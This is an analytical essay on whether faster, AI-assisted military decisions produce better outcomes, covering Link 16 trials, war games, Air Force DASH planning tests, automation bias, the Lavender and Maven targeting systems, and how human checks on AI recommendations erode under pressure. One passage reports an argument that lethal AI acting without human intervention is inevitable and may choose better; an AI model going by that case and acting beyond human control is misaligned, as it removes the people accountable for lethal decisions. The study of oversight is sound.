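Network-centric warfare was the American idea of the 1990s and 2000s that linking sensors, commanders and weapons would give faster and better decisions. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski made it famous in a 1998 article with Garstka. According to the Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare*, Cebrowski was inspired by the retailer Wal-Mart, which passed data from its tills straight to its suppliers. His doctrine holds that a networked force shares information better, which gives everyone a better picture of events, and that units with a common picture can coordinate without waiting for orders and become much more effective. In 2001 Cebrowski took charge of the Pentagon's new Office of Force Transformation, which promoted these ideas. After the war in Afghanistan began that year, advocates writing for AFCEA, an association for military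 communications, credited American success to the links between special forces on the ground and aircraft already in service.

The best evidence for the doctrine comes from an Air Force trial in the mid-1990s, which RAND, an American research organisation, analysed in 2005. F-15 fighters flew more than 12,000 training sorties against other fighters, in fights from two against two to eight against sixteen. Some F-15s had only voice radio, while others also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft detected by any friendly aircraft. An AWACS radar aircraft directed both groups. The opponents had only voice radio, and their capability stayed the same throughout.

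| | Enemy aircraft "shot down" per F-15 lost, voice only | With Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

The figures in RAND's report show how much faster Link 16 can be than voice. By voice, a controller can describe about three aircraft in ten seconds, and information more than ten seconds old is of little use in a jet fight. If four F-15s and their AWACS meet four enemy fighters, the controller has nine aircraft to track, and describing them in turn would update each one only every 30 seconds. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one aircraft's position, so in principle it can update all nine in less than a tenth of a second.

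Pilots told the RAND team that with this information, a wingman who would once have guarded his leader could attack as well. They said they could also get into a good position before their own radars had picked up the enemy, and that one F-15 could chase an enemy towards others waiting with their radars off.

This is much better evidence than the Army's trial with one brigade. The sample was large, the gain was the same by day and by night, and the two groups of F-15s differed mainly in the data link. Its main weakness is that an opponent with his own data link, or one who could jam Link 16, might have wiped out much of the advantage. Pilots in a training fight also don't fear death, but that was true of both groups.

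The explanation is less certain than the kill ratios. The RAND team formally interviewed two pilots with Link 16 experience and discussed the findings with four more. They had no data on how pilots made decisions during the fights, and they called the analysis "not fully conclusive". The Office of Force Transformation paid for the study, and Garstka, who had helped write the doctrine, was the project monitor. Their involvement is some reason to be careful with the conclusion that the kill ratios confirm the doctrine, but no reason to doubt the ratios themselves, which the Air Force had published in 1997.

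The result supports part of the argument for speed, since pilots who understood the situation sooner won more often. With voice radio, they had spent most of their attention turning spoken reports into a mental map. Link 16 drew the map for them, and RAND describes the benefit as "freed time", which pilots could use to weigh more options. The software took over clerical work, as Delta did in Ukraine, but the pilots still made the decisions.

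### The Stryker brigade

RAND's companion study, also published in 2005, compared the Army's new Stryker brigade, an infantry force in wheeled armoured vehicles with networked digital maps and its own reconnaissance units, with a light infantry brigade that had no such network. In a mock attack on a town at the Army's training centre in Louisiana, the light brigade lost about ten soldiers for every one the enemy lost, while the Stryker brigade lost about one. About 80% of useful information reached the Stryker brigade's commanders, compared with about 10% in the light brigade. The Stryker brigade took about three hours to decide and issue orders, compared with about 48 for the light brigade.

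A tenfold improvement is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to credit to the network because the Stryker brigade also had armoured vehicles, many more scouts and a different organisation, any of which would have helped it to take a town. Evaluators had the same difficulty when they planned the vehicle's official trials. The National Research Council's *Operational Test Design and Evaluation of the Interim Armored Vehicle* notes that the Army had made the unusual request that its testers assess the vehicle and the brigade concept together. The comparison can show that the whole package beat light infantry in that exercise, but not how much of the gain came from faster decisions.

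### An enemy who was allowed to win

In the summer of 2002 US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, ran a war game called Millennium Challenge. It involved more than 13,000 people and cost about $250 million. The American side, Blue, had the latest networks and a large database about its opponent, a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opponent, Red.

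Blue demanded that Red surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. He expected Blue to listen to his radios and telephones, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch his aircraft. Red then fired a salvo of missiles while small boats attacked at close range, overwhelming the fleet's defences. The simulation scored 16 American warships as lost, including an aircraft carrier.

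The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They ordered Red to leave some of its air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and would not let it shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command of Red in protest. Joint Forces Command announced that the game had validated its main concepts, but in its own report, released years later, it acknowledged that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

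The officers who ran the exercise had some reasonable excuses. Real troops were waiting at training ranges booked for only a few weeks, so the game could not end in its first days. The simulation had also placed the fleet closer to the shore than an admiral probably would have, and critics of Van Riper say that some of his boats were too small for the missiles they fired. The simulated sinking is therefore weaker evidence about American warships than popular accounts suggest. But the exercise still could not count as validation, because the organisers had decided who would win.

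Van Riper did get inside his enemy's decision loop, and Boyd's followers may fairly claim him as an example. But Blue had nearly all the computers. Red was quick because one commander decided early and his subordinates knew what to do when the signal came.

### The end of effects-based operations

One of the concepts being tested was effects-based operations, or planning backwards from the result a commander wants. If he wants to disable the enemy's air defences, bombing a power station may be enough. American air planners had used this reasoning against Iraq in 1991. Joint Forces Command then extended it to whole countries, treating an enemy's politics, economy and society as connected systems. A database was supposed to show how pressure in one place would produce results in another.

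General Richard Myers said similarly after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that American forces had gone after the pillars of the regime. But *Iraq 2003 (Part 3)* (Scholtz, 2005) points out that 82% of the targets that aircraft hit were Iraqi troops or military vehicles.

In August 2008 General James Mattis, the head of Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using the concept of effects-based operations and its vocabulary. He wrote that it assumed "a level of unachievable predictability", because nobody can foresee how a society or its leaders will react. He also thought it encouraged headquarters to micromanage. He kept the method for systems such as power grids and road networks, where an engineer can trace what depends on what.

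Two Air Force colonels, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, replied in *Joint Force Quarterly* that the approach had worked in combat, and that Joint Forces Command had added databases and jargon it didn't need. This seems partly right, and Mattis's memo offers judgements rather than measurements. Still, he was rejecting his own command's concept six years after the command had called it validated.

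### Why uncertainty comes back

Carl von Clausewitz thought that friction more or less accounted for the difference between real war and war on paper. He illustrated it with a traveller who decides towards evening to cover two more stages of his journey, expecting four or five hours on a paved road with good horses. At the next station he finds no fresh horses, or only bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and nightfall, and in the end he is glad to find any bed at all. In an army of many thousands, each soldier can meet such delays and hold up the others.

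Barry Watts, one of Biddle's critics over the Gulf War, argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that computers would not change this, for reasons that have little to do with their quality. People under stress can take in only so much. The knowledge that matters is scattered among many people and places and goes out of date, so no headquarters can gather all of it in time. Small differences can also grow into large ones, so even good data may not show what will happen next.

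Better information tends to change what commanders are uncertain about. A brigade commander in the 1980s might not have known where his own companies were. A commander with a digital map knows that, but he may wonder how old the enemy symbols are, and whether two of them are the same tank. Something like this happened in Iraq in 2003. Garstka told AFCEA that the network had improved information tenfold to a hundredfold, and that commanders had never had such a picture on so large a scale. But he admitted that it showed their own forces clearly and the enemy's only vaguely, because data on the two were on different networks.

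Friction is a weaker argument against speed than it may seem. Watts thought that a side can gain a lot by suffering less friction than its enemy. He gave air combat as an example, since most pilots who are shot down never see their attacker in time. Link 16 fits his account well. Friction does rule out plans that depend on having no uncertainty, such as the effects-based database. Whether it also rules out letting software approve strikes depends on how the uncertainty is then handled. If the officer who approved strikes was also the one who noticed that a symbol was 20 minutes old, removing him saves time but leaves nobody to notice.

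### When a system fits its problem

Friction cannot explain why the same sensors succeeded at Khe Sanh and disappointed in Laos. In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy intelligence officer, argues that performance depends on how well an organisation's way of handling information fits the problem. Some problems are constrained, meaning stable and well understood, while others keep changing. Some organisations handle information in a standard way set from above, while others let users improvise. Combining the two kinds of problem with the two kinds of organisation gives four types.

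| | Constrained problem | Unconstrained problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods set from above | Managed practice: performs well | Insulated practice: performs badly, because the staff perfect a routine that no longer matches events |
| Users improvise | Problematic practice: performs badly, because incompatible local fixes get in one another's way | Adaptive practice: performs well |

His example of managed practice is older than the digital computer. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, staff at radar stations on the English coast telephoned sightings to a room at the headquarters of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command. Staff there compared reports that often disagreed, settled on a single position for each raid, and passed it on to operations rooms across the country, where people moved counters over a large map and controllers guided the fighters by radio. The colour of each counter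 matched a segment on the clock, so anyone could see how old the information was.

The problem suited Britain's air defence system. German bombers had to cross the Channel to reach targets the British could mostly guess, and their fighter escorts had fuel for only a few minutes over London. Britain had also spent years practising, and had made some bad mistakes. Three days after war was declared in 1939, a false alarm sent fighters up over Essex, and British Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes.

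Speed mattered a lot in 1940, because a squadron that took off a few minutes late would still be climbing when the bombers arrived. But Fighter Command got its speed from routine, and people made every decision. Comparing reports took time, but a controller who acted on the first radar report would have launched sooner and more often sent fighters up when there was no raid. In 1941 the same organisation, with better aircraft, went on the offensive over northern France, where the Germans could choose whether to fight. It lost several times as many fighters as it shot down.

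Lindsay's example of insulated practice comes from his service with a special operations unit in Iraq's Anbar province in 2007 and 2008. The unit had excellent systems for hunting individual insurgents and kept improving them, but the war increasingly depended on alliances with local tribes, which the systems recorded poorly.

Igloo White fits this type too. The staff in Thailand got better at hitting trucks, but the war depended on whether enough supplies got through. At Khe Sanh the problem was narrow and the sensors suited it. Wal-Mart's tills also sent clean data in a single format about a stable business, which may be why it was a misleading model for war.

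Lindsay's theory rests on a handful of cases that he chose, and sorting problems into constrained and unconstrained takes judgement. The theory's advantage is that analysts can sort a problem before they know the result. For example, a fleet waiting for missiles in open water has a constrained problem, while a battalion in a town whose loyalties are shifting has an unconstrained one. Lindsay has since worked with the economist Avi Goldfarb on what this implies for AI.

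### Was the technology just immature?

Supporters of AI can answer most of this history by saying that the computers of the time weren't good enough and that today's are. The Hudson Institute article argues that network-centric warfare disappointed in Afghanistan and Iraq partly because headquarters collected far more information than anyone could process, much of it duplicated, vague or contradictory. It says AI can now sort such data, so the quick decisions that Cebrowski wanted are becoming possible. The article offers no test data, but the claim is plausible.

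This answer is largely right for the digitised brigade of 1997, because a network that loses most of its messages has a technical fault that engineers can fix. Delta now gives Ukrainian units roughly the shared map that the US Army wanted for Force XXI, and gunners fire much sooner as a result. The foreword to Nalty's history acknowledges more generally that "what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another".

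In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) argues that the Pentagon has repeatedly redesigned itself around a technology before the technology worked. Plummer is a former Army officer and a vice president at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He cites Future Combat Systems, a force of networked and unmanned vehicles that the Army began planning around 2000 and cancelled after spending tens of billions of dollars. He also cites the 1950s, when the Army reorganised each division into five "battle groups" to fight with tactical nuclear weapons. The groups were too small for long battles, and the Army had to reorganise again.

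Future Combat Systems looks like a good idea that came too early, because unmanned vehicles have since become common in Ukraine. The nuclear weapons of the 1950s worked, but no president was willing to use them, and better engineering would not have changed that.

Plummer also argues that AI is still too brittle to organise an army around. He mentions a test in which marines reached an autonomous sensor undetected by hiding in a cardboard box. That test is several years old and AI has improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about current systems. His broader point is less dated. Commercial AI does well partly because its data is plentiful and clean, whereas on a battlefield the enemy is trying to corrupt the data.

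AI could fix some of Igloo White's problems but not others. Modern AI could probably make its alarms much more reliable. Suppose the sensors pick up 1,000 noises in a night, and 20 of them are trucks. The software recognises 19 of the trucks but also mistakes 5% of the other noises, such as thunder and frogs, for trucks. That makes 49 false alarms, so only 28% of the alarms are real. If better software still recognises 19 trucks but mistakes only 0.5% of the other noises, there are about five false alarms, and 79% of the alarms are real.

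If the North Vietnamese respond by putting 50 loudspeakers in the jungle playing engine sounds, and 45 of them fool the software, the share of real alarms drops back to 28%. Deciding faster about each alarm would only send aircraft to the loudspeakers sooner. The designers can then teach the software to recognise loudspeakers, and the North Vietnamese can respond again. The advantage goes to the side that changes its methods sooner, which is the kind of speed that Clark and his colleagues at Hudson think matters most.

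No processor could have solved the other problems in Laos. The forces in the South needed only about 30 truckloads a day, and North Vietnam could choose when to fight. Better software might have increased North Vietnam's losses for every truckload it delivered, perhaps by a lot, but North Vietnam would still have decided whether to accept them. Mattis's objection to the effects-based database also still partly applies with better computing. AI can find patterns in how a society has behaved, but a government under attack may do something it has never done before, perhaps because it has noticed what its enemy expects.

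Plummer wants an independent team to try to break every AI system before it enters a kill chain. Joint Forces Command had such a team in 2002, but restricted what the team could do after it sank the simulated fleet.

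## Do faster machine recommendations give better decisions?

A recommendation that arrives in seconds helps only if it is good or somebody can tell when it isn't. Jon Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb have studied which parts of a decision AI can take over from commanders and their staff.

### Cheap predictions

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, and judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. When the battery's drone films something under the trees, the video is data. Working out that the shape is a rocket launcher is prediction, deciding whether to shell a launcher parked 80 metres from a farmhouse is judgement, and firing is action.

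Machine learning has made prediction much easier, which makes good data and sound judgement more valuable. Suppose a staff that could identify 50 vehicles a day gets software that identifies 2,000. Somebody now has to decide which of the 2,000 are worth hitting and at what risk, and the software needs a steady supply of video that the enemy hasn't tampered with.

A commander can sometimes make the judgement in advance by writing a standing order that software applies to thousands of cases. This moves authority up to whoever writes the order. If the right answer depends on local details, such as who lives in a farmhouse, somebody has to judge each case, and authority moves down to junior people near the front. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how easily someone can define the judgement.

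| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They think war usually lacks both good data and clear aims. The enemy hides and feeds sensors false information, while allies and government departments disagree about what they want. If software solves one problem well, the enemy will also try to change the problem, perhaps by moving launchers to places where any strike would cause outrage.

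They therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex. People have to collect the data, negotiate access to it, repair the software and judge its output. They see a precedent in guided weapons, which let forces do more with fewer bombs but required more elaborate command systems. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), a longer version of the argument, concludes that AI will make people more important in war.

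One American example, however, looks much more like machines replacing people than like growing complexity. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting software and 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The figure of 20 may leave out the engineers who keep Maven running, but there would have to be very many of them to close the gap.

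The complexity may arise between allied armies instead. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO officials at a base in Sicily have acknowledged that differing confidence thresholds and rules in members' AI systems are a problem. She imagines two allied teams receiving the same intelligence. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, while the other waits for human review, so the strike is late and aircraft waste fuel. She suggests common thresholds, under which a high-confidence identification could allow immediate action, a medium one would need human review and a low one would mean collecting more information. So Goldfarb and Lindsay may be wrong about the size of a targeting cell but right that coordination gets harder.

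### What language models change

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI works because stable institutions surround it. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and bills because it has standardised maps and records of millions of earlier trips, and it operates under laws that its customers and drivers mostly obey. Wars tend to break out where institutions are weak, and fighting damages those that remain. Lindsay therefore doesn't expect war "at machine speed" to arrive.

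He tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks suited to machine learning:

- The inputs and outputs are well defined.
- There are large sets of examples to learn from.
- Goals and feedback are clear.
- The task needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
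- Users can tolerate some error.
- The task does not change quickly.
- The task needs no physical dexterity.

Lindsay thinks almost all of these conditions are hard to meet in war, and that tolerance for error is the most likely exception. The condition about change is a particular problem for advocates of speed, because if AI makes war faster, the tasks it has learned will go out of date sooner.

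Two of the conditions hold less well than they once did. Language models learn from very large amounts of general text, so they can attempt a new task from written instructions without thousands of examples of it. Newer models can also handle long chains of reasoning that draw on wide background knowledge. Lindsay is right that these models still work by statistical prediction, but that point is less decisive than it was in 2023. Agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, combine many predictions into a plan and carry it out, so they do part of the action step and make many small choices along the way.

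The point about judgement has held up better, although it has also shifted. A commander can now write "spare the bridge unless their tanks reach it" in plain English, and software can apply the order to situations he never listed, so he can decide more in advance than he could in 2020. But if the tanks stop 300 metres short and refugees start crossing the bridge, the software has to predict what he would want. The prediction may be correct, but he may not know what he wants until he hears about the refugees.

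Lindsay also revives an argument from the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme because he believed nobody could build reliable software for it. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war, and that the enemy could change its missiles on the day of the attack. He also noted that military software usually becomes reliable only when programmers fix it in the field.

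Ukraine's experience with Delta supports him on that last point. According to Kreps, Delta's developers sent improvements to units within days during the fighting. But they had a long war in which to do it. An army that expects AI to win the first week would have to rely on software that has never been used against that enemy.

Lindsay expects military AI to work for tasks that armies have already made routine, and he thought logistics and administration were more promising uses than combat. The reported use of Maven to speed up targeting in Iran looks like a counterexample, though he could reply that targeting had become a bureaucratic routine with standard forms and steps. That reply is convincing only if somebody applied the eight conditions before the system went into service.

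### Machines against planners in Las Vegas

The best public test of machine recommendations is a series of US Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each of the three trials in 2025, software teams built tools for one part of the work of battle managers, the people who match aircraft and weapons to targets. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, or with the tools themselves. AFCEA reported the results of the first trial. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, covers the second, as does Breaking Defense's more sceptical *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the figures for the third.

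| Trial | People alone | With machines | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Comparison group | Average decision time cut sevenfold | Three times as many valid solutions, with error rates about equal |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people officially, but some plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of people's plans usable, 97% of the best tool's |

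In DASH-3, the best tool was about twenty times as fast as the crews, and its plans were usable twice as often. In DASH-1, crews with the software decided faster and produced more valid solutions. These results are evidence against the view that speed always reduces accuracy.

The second trial was less favourable to the machines. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that their plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. According to the official account, in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The developers had two weeks, so it is reasonable to expect a finished system to do better.

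Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trials, explained the limits of the third trial in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately given the crews problems outside their training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing, probably about 20 pages long, and Ohlund said the people often forgot parts of it but the computer did not.

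The company behind the best tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so its software could read them. The Air Force supplied the commander's aims in writing. The tool therefore had good data and a defined judgement, the conditions in which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do better. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to prepare the data while the enemy's actions were changing the situation. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and a typical human performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

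But people in wars do face problems they have never trained for, so the crews' 48% isn't just a product of an unfair test. Such a tool would probably most help planners facing an unfamiliar problem.

Generating options was also only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists between a problem and a plan that units can carry out. If the steps all took equally long, doing this one instantly would make the whole process only about 8% faster. If generating options took half the total time, doing it instantly would make the process twice as fast. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

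The trials provide little evidence on whether a person should check the plans before anyone acts on them. If an officer spent five minutes checking the chosen plan, the total time would rise from the machine's one minute to six, against 19 for people working alone, so the headquarters would keep most of the time saved. Skipping the check would save five minutes, which might matter against a fleeting target, but it would mean flying the mission with any subtle mistakes still in the plan.

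In DASH-2, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem, so in practice software will have to choose which few he sees.

The Air Force has continued the trials. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that a two-week event in May showed a "significant acceleration in decision-making speed", though the analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on another round in September.

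### Do people check what they approve?

The sociological evidence on how headquarters use AI comes mainly from *AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025). Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, drew on interviews with 126 people in the armed forces, government, think tanks and technology companies of the United States, Britain and Israel. He found that armed forces use AI to process more data than people could, and that it does not replace commanders. He thinks the bigger change is that civilian technologists now work alongside military staff inside headquarters, in what he calls a military-tech complex.

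The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* describes some of his examples, including planning aids and Hermes, a language model that can summarise intelligence and suggest hypotheses, though people must interpret the results. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that AI brings new kinds of people into an army. One weakness of this evidence is that people who build or use these systems have good reasons to tell an interviewer that humans are still in charge.

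Amer Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, thinks King's own chapters on Gaza contradict him. They describe Israeli officers who had 20 seconds to confirm that a target proposed by the Lavender system was male before authorising a strike. At that pace, Alnajar argues, people only approve what the algorithm has selected. King answers that even when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is not meaningful oversight.

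The facts are in dispute. Kahn and her colleagues say that early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the important judgement came earlier, when commanders decided how uncertain an identification could be. That supports King's view that people were responsible, but it does little to show that the officer at the screen was checking anything.

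Alnajar also complains that King mentions automation bias only once. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

American forces have suffered from both too little trust in machines and too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Kreps says that Aegis misidentified the airliner, but she also reports that investigators blamed operators for misreading ambiguous signals. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews trusted an automated classification over contrary evidence, which contributed to the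 shooting down of two friendly aircraft. On Kahn's account, removing the officer from the decision would have prevented the Vincennes disaster, but a more sceptical officer might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns.

To measure these tendencies, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They asked people to identify aircraft with the help of a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered.

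In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 236 completed it. Each cadet made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or an analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They had thought cadets might defer more, because officers feel pressure to decide quickly, or less, because of their training. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

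This is encouraging, but it comes from one survey that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. The researchers call their findings limited and say they cannot prove that West Point's training made the difference. The students looked at a few pictures for a small course bonus, so the result may not hold for an officer who has already approved 200 good recommendations that day.

Accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and an alert officer catches six, so four wrong strikes go ahead. Engineers then improve the software until only four in 100 are wrong, but the officer relaxes and catches just one, so three wrong strikes still go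 ahead. If the army uses its new speed to process 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from four to 30.

Time pressure probably adds to this, and it may also matter whether an officer sees the AI's answer before or after giving their own. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) examined both factors. Earlier research had found that showing the AI's answer afterwards slowed people down but reduced overreliance. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more heavily on the AI when its answer came first, but not necessarily when it came second.

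In the pilot studies, many people said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, so the researchers also tested whether a person's overreliance in the first half of a session predicted overreliance in the second. If it does, an army could find out before a war which officers tend to approve every AI recommendation.

### When the belt speeds up

Andrew Hill and Gerras, his colleague at the US Army War College, think that no amount of selection or training will solve this. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, takes its title from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps accelerating. When they fall behind, they eat the chocolates or stuff them into their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates at the end of the line and tells the operator to speed it up.

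American policy assumes that people and machines together will do better than either alone. Hill and Gerras argue that this assumption fails in a fast war. Sensors and drones will require more decisions than people can make, and officers will find ways to clear the backlog. One will approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, another will accept everything, and a third will change the settings without permission, perhaps so that the software handles more cases by itself. Each fix solves the immediate problem but may cause a larger failure elsewhere, because every part of the system depends on the others.

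They say officers will at best "maintain an illusion of human control". They think AI that kills without human intervention is probably inevitable, and that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a hurried officer advised by software.

Their account of how officers behave under pressure is convincing, and one of the Lavender users they quote described himself as a mere "stamp of approval", but they offer no evidence that a machine alone would choose targets better. They also treat the pace of recommendations as given. The enemy sets the pace in a missile attack, but in an air campaign the attacker's headquarters decides how many targets its software proposes each hour. It can lower that number or assign more officers to the task. If officers can't keep up, headquarters has as much reason to slow the recommendations as to remove the officers.

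Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, agrees that speed is pushing aside human judgement, which he wants to protect. His main concern in *The Triage Trap* (2026) is that software filters out possible targets before anyone is asked to approve one. With automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine prefers. In the triage trap, the commander sees only one target to accept or refuse. Training commanders to be sceptical won't help much, because they don't know which targets are missing.

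Talbert gives an example from an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was searching hotel camera footage for a man, who slipped out by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera low and showed the analysts better matches elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the video by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert accepts that this is one anecdote, but it shows why the 300 options per problem in DASH-2 may not give a commander more choice, since a commander who sees only three of them leaves most of the decision to whoever designed the ranking.

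Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require the software to show rival explanations, alternative targets and its uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He also proposes three safeguards for the people using it. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike. Analysts should record their own view before they see the machine's confidence level, a method close to the one that was slower but safer in earlier experiments. Whoever authorises a strike should first write one sentence explaining why the target meets the criteria now.

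Talbert would relax some of these rules for missile defence and drone swarms. For other strikes, the added work looks modest. If the sentence takes 15 seconds to write, 400 strikes a day would take 100 minutes of officers' time. Hill and Gerras would expect a tired officer to start pasting in the sentence from the previous strike, and Talbert also warns that people under pressure may turn his safeguards into a ritual.

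## Why can fast targeting fail to bring a political result?

Even if the software recommends good targets and alert officers check every one, the strikes still have to make the enemy's government do something, such as withdraw its troops or sign a treaty. That government decides whether the damage is bad enough to give way, and its decision depends partly on political will, meaning how much it and its people are ready to sacrifice.

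### The side with more at stake

Clausewitz wrote that "the political object is the goal, war is the means of reaching it", as quoted in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. He reasoned that the value a state puts on its aim should determine how much it sacrifices and for how long, and that it should make peace once the sacrifice exceeds that value.

In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack used a similar idea in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* to explain how the United States had failed in Vietnam while winning most of the battles. North Vietnam could not invade the United States, so Americans had little reason to accept heavy losses, and they quarrelled more about the war the longer it went on. For the North Vietnamese, the war would settle who governed their country. Mack concluded that the weaker side can win without defeating the stronger side's army, by fighting on until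 the stronger side's public turns against the war.

Faster targeting can decide a contest of wills, but only if it changes the ratio of losses enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong country would give up its aim after losing 5,000 soldiers and a weak one after losing 200,000, and that the weak one loses 20 soldiers for every one it kills. The strong country reaches its limit first, when the weak one has lost only 100,000. If faster targeting doubles the rate of losses on both sides, the strong country still gives up first, in half the time. If it raises the ratio to 35 to one, the weak country loses another 75,000 soldiers before the strong one gives up. At 50 to one, the weak country reaches its limit first, when the strong one has lost 4,000.

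Unequal stakes don't always help the weaker side. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that the stronger side won about 70% of wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. He thought the two sides' choice of strategy mattered more than how much each cared. It is also easy to say after a war that the winner must have cared more, and Boyd's theory is hard to test for the same reason. But an observer can usually tell before a war whether a government would be fighting for its survival.

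American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then fought an insurgency for years. Their special operations task force became one of the fastest targeting organisations of its time. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded it, later said that it went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, largely because analysts used what they learned from one raid to plan the next within hours. Yet Iraq Body Count, a research group, recorded more civilian deaths in 2006 than in any other year of the war. Violence fell steeply in the second half of 2007, after Sunni tribes had changed sides and more American troops had arrived. The raids probably helped then, but two years of faster raiding had not been enough to reduce the violence before that.

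*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) recounts how the Taliban held out through several weeks of bombing in Afghanistan in 2001. They fell once American aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground. Over the next twenty years they learned to survive air attack, partly by sheltering in Pakistan, and they retook Kabul in the summer of 2021. American commanders could strike faster by then than in 2001, but the Taliban meant to stay in the country and the Americans had been looking for a way to leave.

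### What Maven did in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began a joint air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Planners of the American part, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems and let a commander choose a target and assign a strike by clicking on a screen.

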